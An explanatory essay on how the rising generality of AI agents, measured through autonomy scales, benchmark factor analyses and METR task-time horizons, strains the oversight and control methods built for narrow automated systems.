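# How the growing generality of AI agents changes safety and oversight requirements

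## What makes an AI agent general, and what oversight means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes sequences of actions toward a goal, such as a Go-playing program or a self-driving car. Most of the agents that companies now sell, however, are language models with tools and memory, and a single one can write software, search the web, run experiments and delegate work to other agents. Engineers and regulators learned to keep automated systems safe mostly from machines that did one job each, and only some of what they learned carries over to agents that do many jobs.

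### From language model to agent

To build a language model, developers first train a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The writing covers law, chemistry, cookery and computer code, so the model gains some competence in all of them, and much of its breadth comes from this stage. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can then work through quite hard problems, but it produces only text.

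A developer turns a language model into an agent by wrapping it in a program that treats some of the model's text as commands. When the model writes a command, such as a database search, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then writes its next command based on that result, and the loop runs until the task is finished or something stops it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) lists the usual parts of an agent: the model, the history of its earlier actions, a set of tools (database queries, web requests, code execution, email), long-term memory and, in many cases, checks that the developer instructs the agent to apply to its own behaviour. A customer service agent, for example, might retrieve a complaint, look up the customer's account, draft a reply, compare the draft with company policy and send it.

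An agent's model determines which steps to take, how many, and in what order during the task, whereas in ordinary software a programmer fixes the steps beforehand. This already makes oversight harder, because whether a step is acceptable can depend on the steps before it. For example, sending an email is usually harmless, but it is riskier if the agent has just opened a confidential file.

### Four dimensions

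*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of "agent" from computer science, the oldest from 1995, and draws out four properties on which agents differ, each with a scale from 0 to 5.

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their scale from the car industry's levels of driving automation. At A.0 the system depends entirely on its principal (whoever it acts for), and at A.5 it performs every task without oversight or control. They do not treat A.5 as a goal, and think it would be acceptable only for a system with limited capabilities and reliably aligned behaviour, in a setting that contains its effects.

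Efficacy is how much an agent can change its surroundings, given its tools and access. The score depends on how large a change the agent can make and on the type of environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulations, "mediated" environments in which people act on the agent's outputs in the real world, and physical environments. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in any of them. One with comprehensive control over a physical environment, such as a controller of critical infrastructure, scores E.5. The type of environment matters enough that slight influence on the physical world and total command of a simulation both score E.3.

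Goal complexity describes how complex an agent's goals can be. Switching off a light is a simple goal, while choosing the right interest rate for a national economy is a complex one with many conflicting subgoals. The scale runs from GC.0, where there is no goal and so no agent, to GC.5, where the agent can interpret vague instructions and generate its own goals without any fixed bound.

Generality is the range of different tasks and settings in which a system performs well. Of the four properties it is the newcomer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concede that not every definition in their survey mentions it, and the 1995 one, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, asks only for something that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A thermostat arguably qualifies. The generality scale in full:

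| Level | Name | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | Null value | No task in any domain |
| G.1 | Single speciality | One specific task, such as one game, with no transfer even to close relatives of it |
| G.2 | Task domain mastery | A set of closely related tasks with a common structure, such as board games |
| G.3 | Multiple task domain mastery | Tasks in several domains that call on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones |
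| G.4 | Majority task domain mastery | Tasks in most of the domains in which people do cognitive work |
| G.5 | Fully general AI system | Every human cognitive task in every domain |

The levels through G.3 describe how varied an agent's own tasks are, while G.4 and G.5 measure the agent against a list of what people do. Being very good at a wide range of tasks that no person attempts would therefore not help an agent reach G.4 or G.5. How to quantify generality is a separate and contested question.

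Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide capability, meaning how difficult a task a system can do, between efficacy and goal complexity rather than giving it its own scale. Capability is still distinct from generality, since either can increase without the other, but people often infer from "it does harder things" that "it does more kinds of thing".

### Four systems compared

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems: AlphaGo, a program built to play Go; ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic; and Waymo, a self-driving car. They scored Claude with its tools switched on, including control of a web browser.

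| Dimension | AlphaGo | Waymo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | G.1 | G.2 | G.3 | G.3 |
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.4 | A.2 | A.3 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.4 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.4 | GC.3 | GC.4 |

AlphaGo chose and played its moves without human approval, though people started and ended the games and dealt with technical faults. Its only aim was to win, and its actions affected only the game. It played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, so it was extremely capable but had almost no generality.

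The Waymo car has the highest autonomy of the four. It drives through traffic on its own, balances safety against speed and passenger comfort, and only occasionally needs help from remote staff. Its efficacy is also high, because it carries people on real streets, where a collision is irreversible. But it is narrow because it can only drive, so authorities can supervise it with road rules, as they do other traffic.

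ChatGPT-3.5 is nearly the opposite. It is rated G.3 because it could translate, give advice, explain and write code, but it did nothing until somebody typed a request, and it could not act online. It could affect the world only through a reader, who might notice that an answer was wrong. The reader was therefore a kind of safety measure, though not a planned one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the same generality score as ChatGPT-3.5 and scores one level higher on each of the other three scales. This is not a controlled comparison, since different companies built the two models about two years apart, but it is consistent with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of how an agent's profile changes. In their account, tools extend what an agent can affect, better reasoning raises both autonomy and goal complexity, and memory lets an agent keep to a plan over time, all without any change in the underlying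 model. The chatbot was already broad. The additions let a broad system act, so some of its outputs take effect without a person reading them first.

These scores are rough, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the efficacy levels as rules of thumb. Their three environments also leave no obvious place for an agent that works directly on real computer systems. Such an agent can delete a company's records or move its money, even though it is not in a simulation, needs no human intermediary and touches no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly in the mediated category, while noting that it could also act more directly through software. The E scale probably understates the efficacy of agents that work entirely inside other people's software.

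### Autonomy as a choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make separately from decisions about the model, its tools and its surroundings. On this view, the table does not show that agents necessarily gain autonomy as they improve. For example, a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has much less autonomy than an agent that can call only a calculator but runs in the background all day with nobody watching.

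The essay takes one agent with one set of tools, gives it one request, for a report on the use of generative AI in the United States, and varies only the user's role. As an operator, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries along the way. A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent, a consultant gives advice when the agent requests it, and an approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or is about to do something consequential. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and otherwise just receives the report. (The essay also proposes that outside bodies certify an agent's maximum level.)

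This seems right, though capability still limits which choices are sensible. An agent that cannot recover from its own mistakes is poorly suited to a user who only observes, whatever its designer permits, except on simple tasks. Commercial pressure also favors more autonomy, because an agent that constantly stops to ask saves its user less work.

Products from late 2026 go well beyond the systems in the table. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes a model that can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. The company sells the same model for financial analysis, scientific research and hardware design. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes "dots", its personal agents for everyday use, as "built to handle everything". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that they complete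 tasks on a user's computer proactively. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include catching a rise in the internet bill, looking for apartments, building a website, and starting a refund request once the user approves. The refund example shows that autonomy can be set differently for different actions, since the same agent watches prices on its own but needs permission to claim money back.

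Such agents remain unreliable on some tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve inference (running trained models). Whether these capabilities amount to G.4 depends on how one counts domains and how often an agent must succeed in a domain for it to count.

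### Oversight and control

Oversight means monitoring, reviewing, correcting or stopping an AI system. The overseer can be a person or another AI system. Oversight is in tension with what makes a system an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include "limited external control" in their description. A system that someone directs at every step is hardly an agent, and much of an agent's value comes from saving people's attention.

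Some writers use "oversight" more narrowly. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how the literatures on management and on AI use "oversight" and "control", and found the two terms thoroughly confused in both research and regulation. They propose distinguishing them by timing and purpose. Control uses technical or operational means, before or during a system's use, to prevent failures. Examples include a sandbox that isolates a program from the rest of a computer and a rule that blocks certain commands. Oversight either happens after the event or is part of management and governance. It aims to detect failures, repair the damage and give organizations a reason to prevent further failures. Examples include audits of activity logs, appeals to a human decision-maker and reports of near misses. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before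 release, also counts as oversight, because finding a fault protects nobody until a control addresses it. Manheim and Homewood call oversight and control together "supervision".

Their distinction is hard to apply in practice, as they partly admit. For example, a human inspector at the end of an automated production line oversees the system from outside if the system is only the line, but is one of the system's controls if the system includes the inspector. A person who watches an agent in real time and can step in also fits both categories. From here on, "oversight" covers both prevention and after-the-fact review, as it does in most regulatory texts. The distinction still matters, though the broad word can hide it, because even a perfect record of a fraudulent payment does not stop the payment.

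According to Manheim and Homewood, preventing failures requires either limits defined beforehand or a person who can judge on the spot what is allowed. In a narrow domain, the limits are often easy to write. An aircraft's automatic flight guidance has specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions for its use, a medical infusion pump has a range of doses, and an industrial robot has a cage. Low-level control of fuel injection runs too fast for a person to follow, but it doesn't need human supervision because engineers have described the system and its possible states completely enough to build the limits in. Manheim and Homewood consider such controls impossible to design when the context can change or nothing constrains the scope of action, at least until researchers can prove claims about much richer models of the world. That may be too strong, because a developer can restrict what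 an agent can access without listing everything it might try, as with the agent that has only a calculator. However, each such restriction makes a general agent less useful.

After-the-fact review works only if the reviewer can tell that something went wrong. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that one can check an agent's document summaries against human ones, but no comparable check exists for an agent with a long plan that trades several values off against each other. They would base how continuous the monitoring is on the agent's autonomy, from periodic review at A.1 to constant monitoring with a means of override at A.4, and base the strictness of safety requirements on its efficacy. Generality affects how broad the rules need to be. Rules for one sector may be enough for a system that works only in that sector, but a general agent can carry a fault from one area into another or behave unexpectedly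 in unanticipated uses.

Safety measures also depend on conditions that nobody wrote down. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that someone on board can take over in heavy rain or after a sensor failure. The plan fails if the operator uses the car to transport children, even though the car hasn't changed and no one has broken a rule.

General agents raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, and the question is which safety measures depended, often without anyone noticing, on the system being narrow or humanlike. Testing can cover the likely situations only if there are few enough of them. The dependence on human likeness is harder to see. An employer who has watched someone do difficult work well will usually trust that person with the easy parts, and with people this is mostly safe. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of agency gives no basis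 for the same trust in machines, because it does not require an agent to have anything like human beliefs. They point out that a robot may cross a room successfully without representing the room as a person would.

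## How generality is measured and how fast it has grown

*Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) bases its definition of generality on whether an AI agent that succeeds at hard tasks also succeeds at easy ones, which is an empirical question. Most other evidence on how general AI systems have become comes from correlations between scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and from the length of the tasks that agents can finish. All of this evidence is indirect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's G scale requires counting the kinds of task an agent can do, which would take a list of kinds that everyone accepted.

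### Success plotted against difficulty

Burden and Hernández-Orallo borrow from item response theory, a method in psychological testing that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. They sort tasks by difficulty and plot an agent's success rate at each level as an "agent characteristic curve". They measure capability by the area under the curve and generality by how steeply the curve falls. They prefer the area to an average success rate because adding impossible tasks can bring any average close to zero but leaves the area unchanged.

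Suppose two agents attempt tasks at five levels of difficulty, each level one unit wide:

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of agent A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Success rate of agent B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 |

The areas are equal, so the agents are equally capable. A's success rate drops from 1 to 0 in a single step while B's slips by a tenth per level, which makes A the more general agent. That looks backwards at first, since B solves some tasks at every level. But when two curves cover the same area, the steeper one has to start falling later, so it leaves fewer failures among the easy tasks. A user could hand A everything up to level 3 unchecked and keep the rest back. B has no range in which anyone can rely on it. It fails a fifth of even the easiest tasks, so someone has to check whatever it does. (B could still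 be the more useful agent where checking is cheap, because it sometimes solves problems that A never will.)

The curve doesn't show why an agent fails easy tasks. Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrate their definitions with a toy grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square within a set number of steps. One of their imagined agents finds the goal only when it lies in the upper half of the grid, where it usually was in training. An agent that failed half of all grids at random could have much the same curve. An overseer who spots the pattern can keep lower-half grids away from the specialized agent, but can't predict which grids the other agent will fail.

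Steepness also doesn't measure breadth across different domains, as Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge. On a test of chess problems, a program that solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it would count as highly general. The result depends on which tasks the tester includes, and it requires a single scale of difficulty for all of them. In the toy world, a grid's difficulty is 1 minus the probability that an agent moving at random reaches the goal in time, but it is hard to think of an equivalent scale that covers both preparing a tax return and writing a poem.

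The same paper defines a quantity called "control", which mostly refers to the predictability of the agent's own behaviour, not to people's control over the agent. In the toy world, control is the maximum possible entropy (a measure of spread) minus the entropy of the squares the agent will probably visit, averaged over the grids in which it usually succeeds. An agent that heads straight for the goal therefore scores higher than one that wanders. Some grids contain pits from which the agent cannot escape, and Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that more control means less risk, because the agent strays less from a route that works. Their argument covers only the grids where the agent usually succeeds, though, and the agent may well fall into pits more often in the others. They also note that deliberate behaviour guarantees nothing if the agent's aims are wrong.

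### One factor behind many scores

Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looks for the same pattern in language models, treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests.

The main tool is the first principal component. Take a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Give each benchmark a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and add up each model's weighted scores. The first principal component is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. Its share of the total variance is $\lambda_1 / K$, where $\lambda_1$ is the variance of that sum and $K$ is the number of benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks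 has the same positive correlation $r$, the share comes to

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

With five unrelated benchmarks the share is 20%, and with five perfectly correlated ones it is 100%.

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen had results on each of five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 60% typical of test batteries given to people. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found about 66% in a sample of 591 models, so the figure depends a good deal on the choice of models and tests.

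Krakauer then dropped the science benchmark and split the models by release date:

| Period | Models | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a long chain of written steps before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second factor emerged at that point, separating depth of search from breadth of recall, but concedes that four models are too few to confirm it. They are too few to confirm much else either, because four models yield at most three components, so the first must explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are. Another explanation for the fall is that by late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks.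 When every model scores within a few points of the others, much of the difference between them is noise. Krakauer says that any benchmark near its ceiling is useless for this kind of analysis.

A bigger question is whether a large common factor reflects a single ability. If pupils aged six to sixteen were tested on spelling, arithmetic and the long jump, their results would correlate strongly because older pupils do better at all three. That wouldn't show that spelling and jumping draw on one ability. Krakauer's sample has the same problem, since it runs from early models that were bad at everything to late ones that are good at everything. Scores could also correlate because the models learned from overlapping collections of text and developers tune them to well-known benchmarks.

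Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, tested how much of the common factor reflects when models were released. The data come from a public leaderboard captured in July 2026 and cover 96 configurations (a model at a particular effort setting) on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or the multi-step use of tools. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance. Zhu then used factor analysis, which considers only the variance that benchmarks share, and extracted three factors. The largest explained 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on it. After Zhu removed the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicted, the largest factor's share fell to 59.6%.

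So age seems to explain part of the common factor but leaves most of it. How much it explains is very uncertain. The estimated drop is 14.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3, and counting each underlying model once gives a fall of 24.1. As Zhu notes, the adjustment also removes real improvement, because later models are better. What remains is not necessarily one ability, since two models released in the same month may differ mainly in how much their developers spent, and spending tends to improve everything.

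If benchmark scores correlate because models have a common ability, training a model to code better should also improve it at chemistry and other tasks, including ones nobody planned to test. If scores correlate because developers have been improving models in every domain at once, training on coding alone would improve little else. Correlations among finished models can't show which explanation is right, but researchers could find out by training a model further in one domain and then testing it in others.

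A single number works surprisingly well for comparing models. Zhu held out each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the others explained 77% of the variance, three factors explained 81%, and release timing and scale alone explained 46%. The three factors' small advantage over the average reversed with another family of prediction methods. The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

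Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, go further and assign every model one capability score. The work comes from the research group Epoch AI, with co-authors at Google DeepMind. They fitted 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks to the formula

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ a slope for the benchmark, and $\sigma$ the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On WinoGrande, an older common-sense test whose difficulty they set to 0 and slope to 1, the formula predicts 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 4 it would predict 17% and 93%.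 The method thus allows comparison of models that never sat the same test, and it shows the best available models gaining about 0.55 units a year.

Ho and colleagues say that no single number really captures a model's capabilities. Their formula assigns a slope to each benchmark, not to each model, so it can't represent the difference between agents A and B. Its errors show some unevenness. Several Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite.

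Neither a high capability score nor a dominant common factor shows that a model is general. If every model's score in law were exactly half its score in coding, the two scores would correlate perfectly, but every model would still be much worse at law than at coding.

### Task length as a yardstick

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that an AI agent completes in 50% of attempts.

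METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization arrives at the figure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.) An agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time as the input. The curve can be written as

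$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness.

This is an agent characteristic curve with human time as the difficulty, so its steepness helps show how far anyone can rely on the agent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tabulates METR's data, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Those two points imply a very gentle slope, with a $\beta$ of roughly 0.6. On the same curve, the agent fails nearly one in five tasks that take a person an hour, and it would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 20 seconds. The 20-second figure is an extrapolation, and METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Still, Opus 4.6 looks far more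 like agent B than like agent A. The slope may be gentle partly because of the scale, since tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI systems.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, based on how long they take people. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, not an employee who knows it well. Success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

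The main limitation of the time horizon as a measure of generality is that nearly all of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Measuring horizons in many domains would therefore reveal much more about generality than measuring them in software alone.

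The software horizon has grown very quickly:

| Model | When METR published the result | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The Information published the figure for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Faisal puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months, which multiplies the horizon by ten each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already calculated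 a tenfold yearly increase and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but the November figures show no slowdown yet.

Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite it was then using. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, according to METR, and the newest models fail few of them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

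METR responded with new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a paper whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks, so the 16-hour warning does not carry over directly to the working-week figure. METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and the models did badly on them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Progress has been fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, as expected, because reinforcement learning works best on them.

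Other researchers have re-examined the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A plausible systematic error in the human times could, however, shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the logistic fit with a more flexible one and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If that is right, the trend exaggerates progress in the years when horizons rose from 3 to 30 minutes, and the more recent doublings took more improvement.

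A harsher criticism is that the benchmark overstates what agents do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on research tasks inside the two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they compare an extrapolation with measurements made in a different way. But METR's own caveats give reason to expect a large gap. Its tasks are self-contained, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when graders assessed the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

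### Progress during 2026

Freelance work is a messier test than METR's software tasks. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often an agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable still falls short of the professional on more than half the projects, but the increase over 13 months suggests that recent progress extends beyond tasks a computer can grade.

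ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, went from nearly unsolved to largely solved within a year. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, a result verified by ARC Prize and quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores shows that results depend on the software around a model as well as the model itself.

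AI systems may also be speeding up their own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's internal data, including results for models the company had not released. Its central estimate is that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

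Outsiders cannot fully check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible reading. Mowshowitz writes that one could still argue from public models alone for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the unreleased models make that much harder to defend.

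Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about the speed of AI progress need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. The public part of METR's case relies heavily on a capability index like the one Ho and colleagues devised, whose units come from the spread of benchmark difficulties. If a model gains two units in the time an earlier one took to gain one, whether it has improved twice as much depends on the choice of scale. Lewis's objection is sound in principle, but it weakens the exact multiple, "twice", more than the conclusion that progress has sped up, which would hold under many reasonable scales, though not all.

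Cotra (2026), who took no part in the assessment, interprets it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its own safety policy. Soon afterwards, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not because of what it had observed in current ones.

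### Forecasts

Several recent forecasts of test results have proved too low. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the longest software horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40 hours by November. Another team estimated from data up to April 2026 that the horizon for models working without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The same team's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. Forecasts about real work have not all been too low. Naam calculates that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, implied horizons more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google reported from inside their companies.

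The AI Futures Project, which wrote that scenario, nevertheless moved its dates earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All of the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately and substantially slow AI development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast is subject to the same uncertainties about how to measure a speed-up and whether faster progress on well-specified tasks extends to judgment.

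A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 expects much slower progress. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

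The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra, the largest gains on the Remote Labor Index and METR's assessment of Anthropic, and some of its members would presumably give earlier dates today. But new evidence alone is unlikely to close a gap of two decades. The AI Futures Project's milestone is more demanding in one respect, because it compares AI with top experts rather than with professionals at the 90th percentile. But the panel's question contains the word "every", so the date depends on the occupation in which AI does worst. AI could outperform people in almost all office work by 2030 and still miss the panel's milestone for decades because it lags in a few occupations.

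## How agents' abilities differ from human abilities

The occupations in which AI does worst are not necessarily the ones people find hardest. Language models have helped to prove famous theorems, yet several of them can't reliably count the coffee mugs in a picture. They get their abilities from predicting text and from training on tasks that someone could score, and there is no reason for this to produce abilities in the order a child acquires them. Many writers call the resulting profile "jagged". Because of it, an overseer who treats a general agent as a digital employee will trust it with tasks it does unreliably.

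### Human abilities as a yardstick

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of what such an adult can do comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on ability tests. It has ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points:

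| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and sound | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled in two years, but the score for storing memories stayed at zero. Storing memories includes recalling the gist of a story later, and remembering a user's correction and applying it unprompted from then on, which employers expect of new employees.

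Newer models have replaced both of these, but their scores don't seem to have been published, and Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so the profile shows where a system falls short of a person but not where it is far ahead. For example, GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that settles open conjectures could not score higher in that subject.

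An average also lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a system with no lasting memory isn't general, however good its mathematics, and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$ and $n$ is the number of domains. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more. At $p = 0$ the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of the scores) takes the formula's place, and $p = -1$ gives the harmonic mean. The final score is the mean of $M_p$ over the whole range:

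$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

Suppose there are only two domains. An agent that scores 50 in both gets 50 for every value of $p$, so its coherence score is 50. An agent that scores 90 and 10 also has an ordinary average of 50, but its geometric mean is 30 and its harmonic mean 18, and its coherence score comes to about 31.5. On the ten domains, GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, not 57%.)

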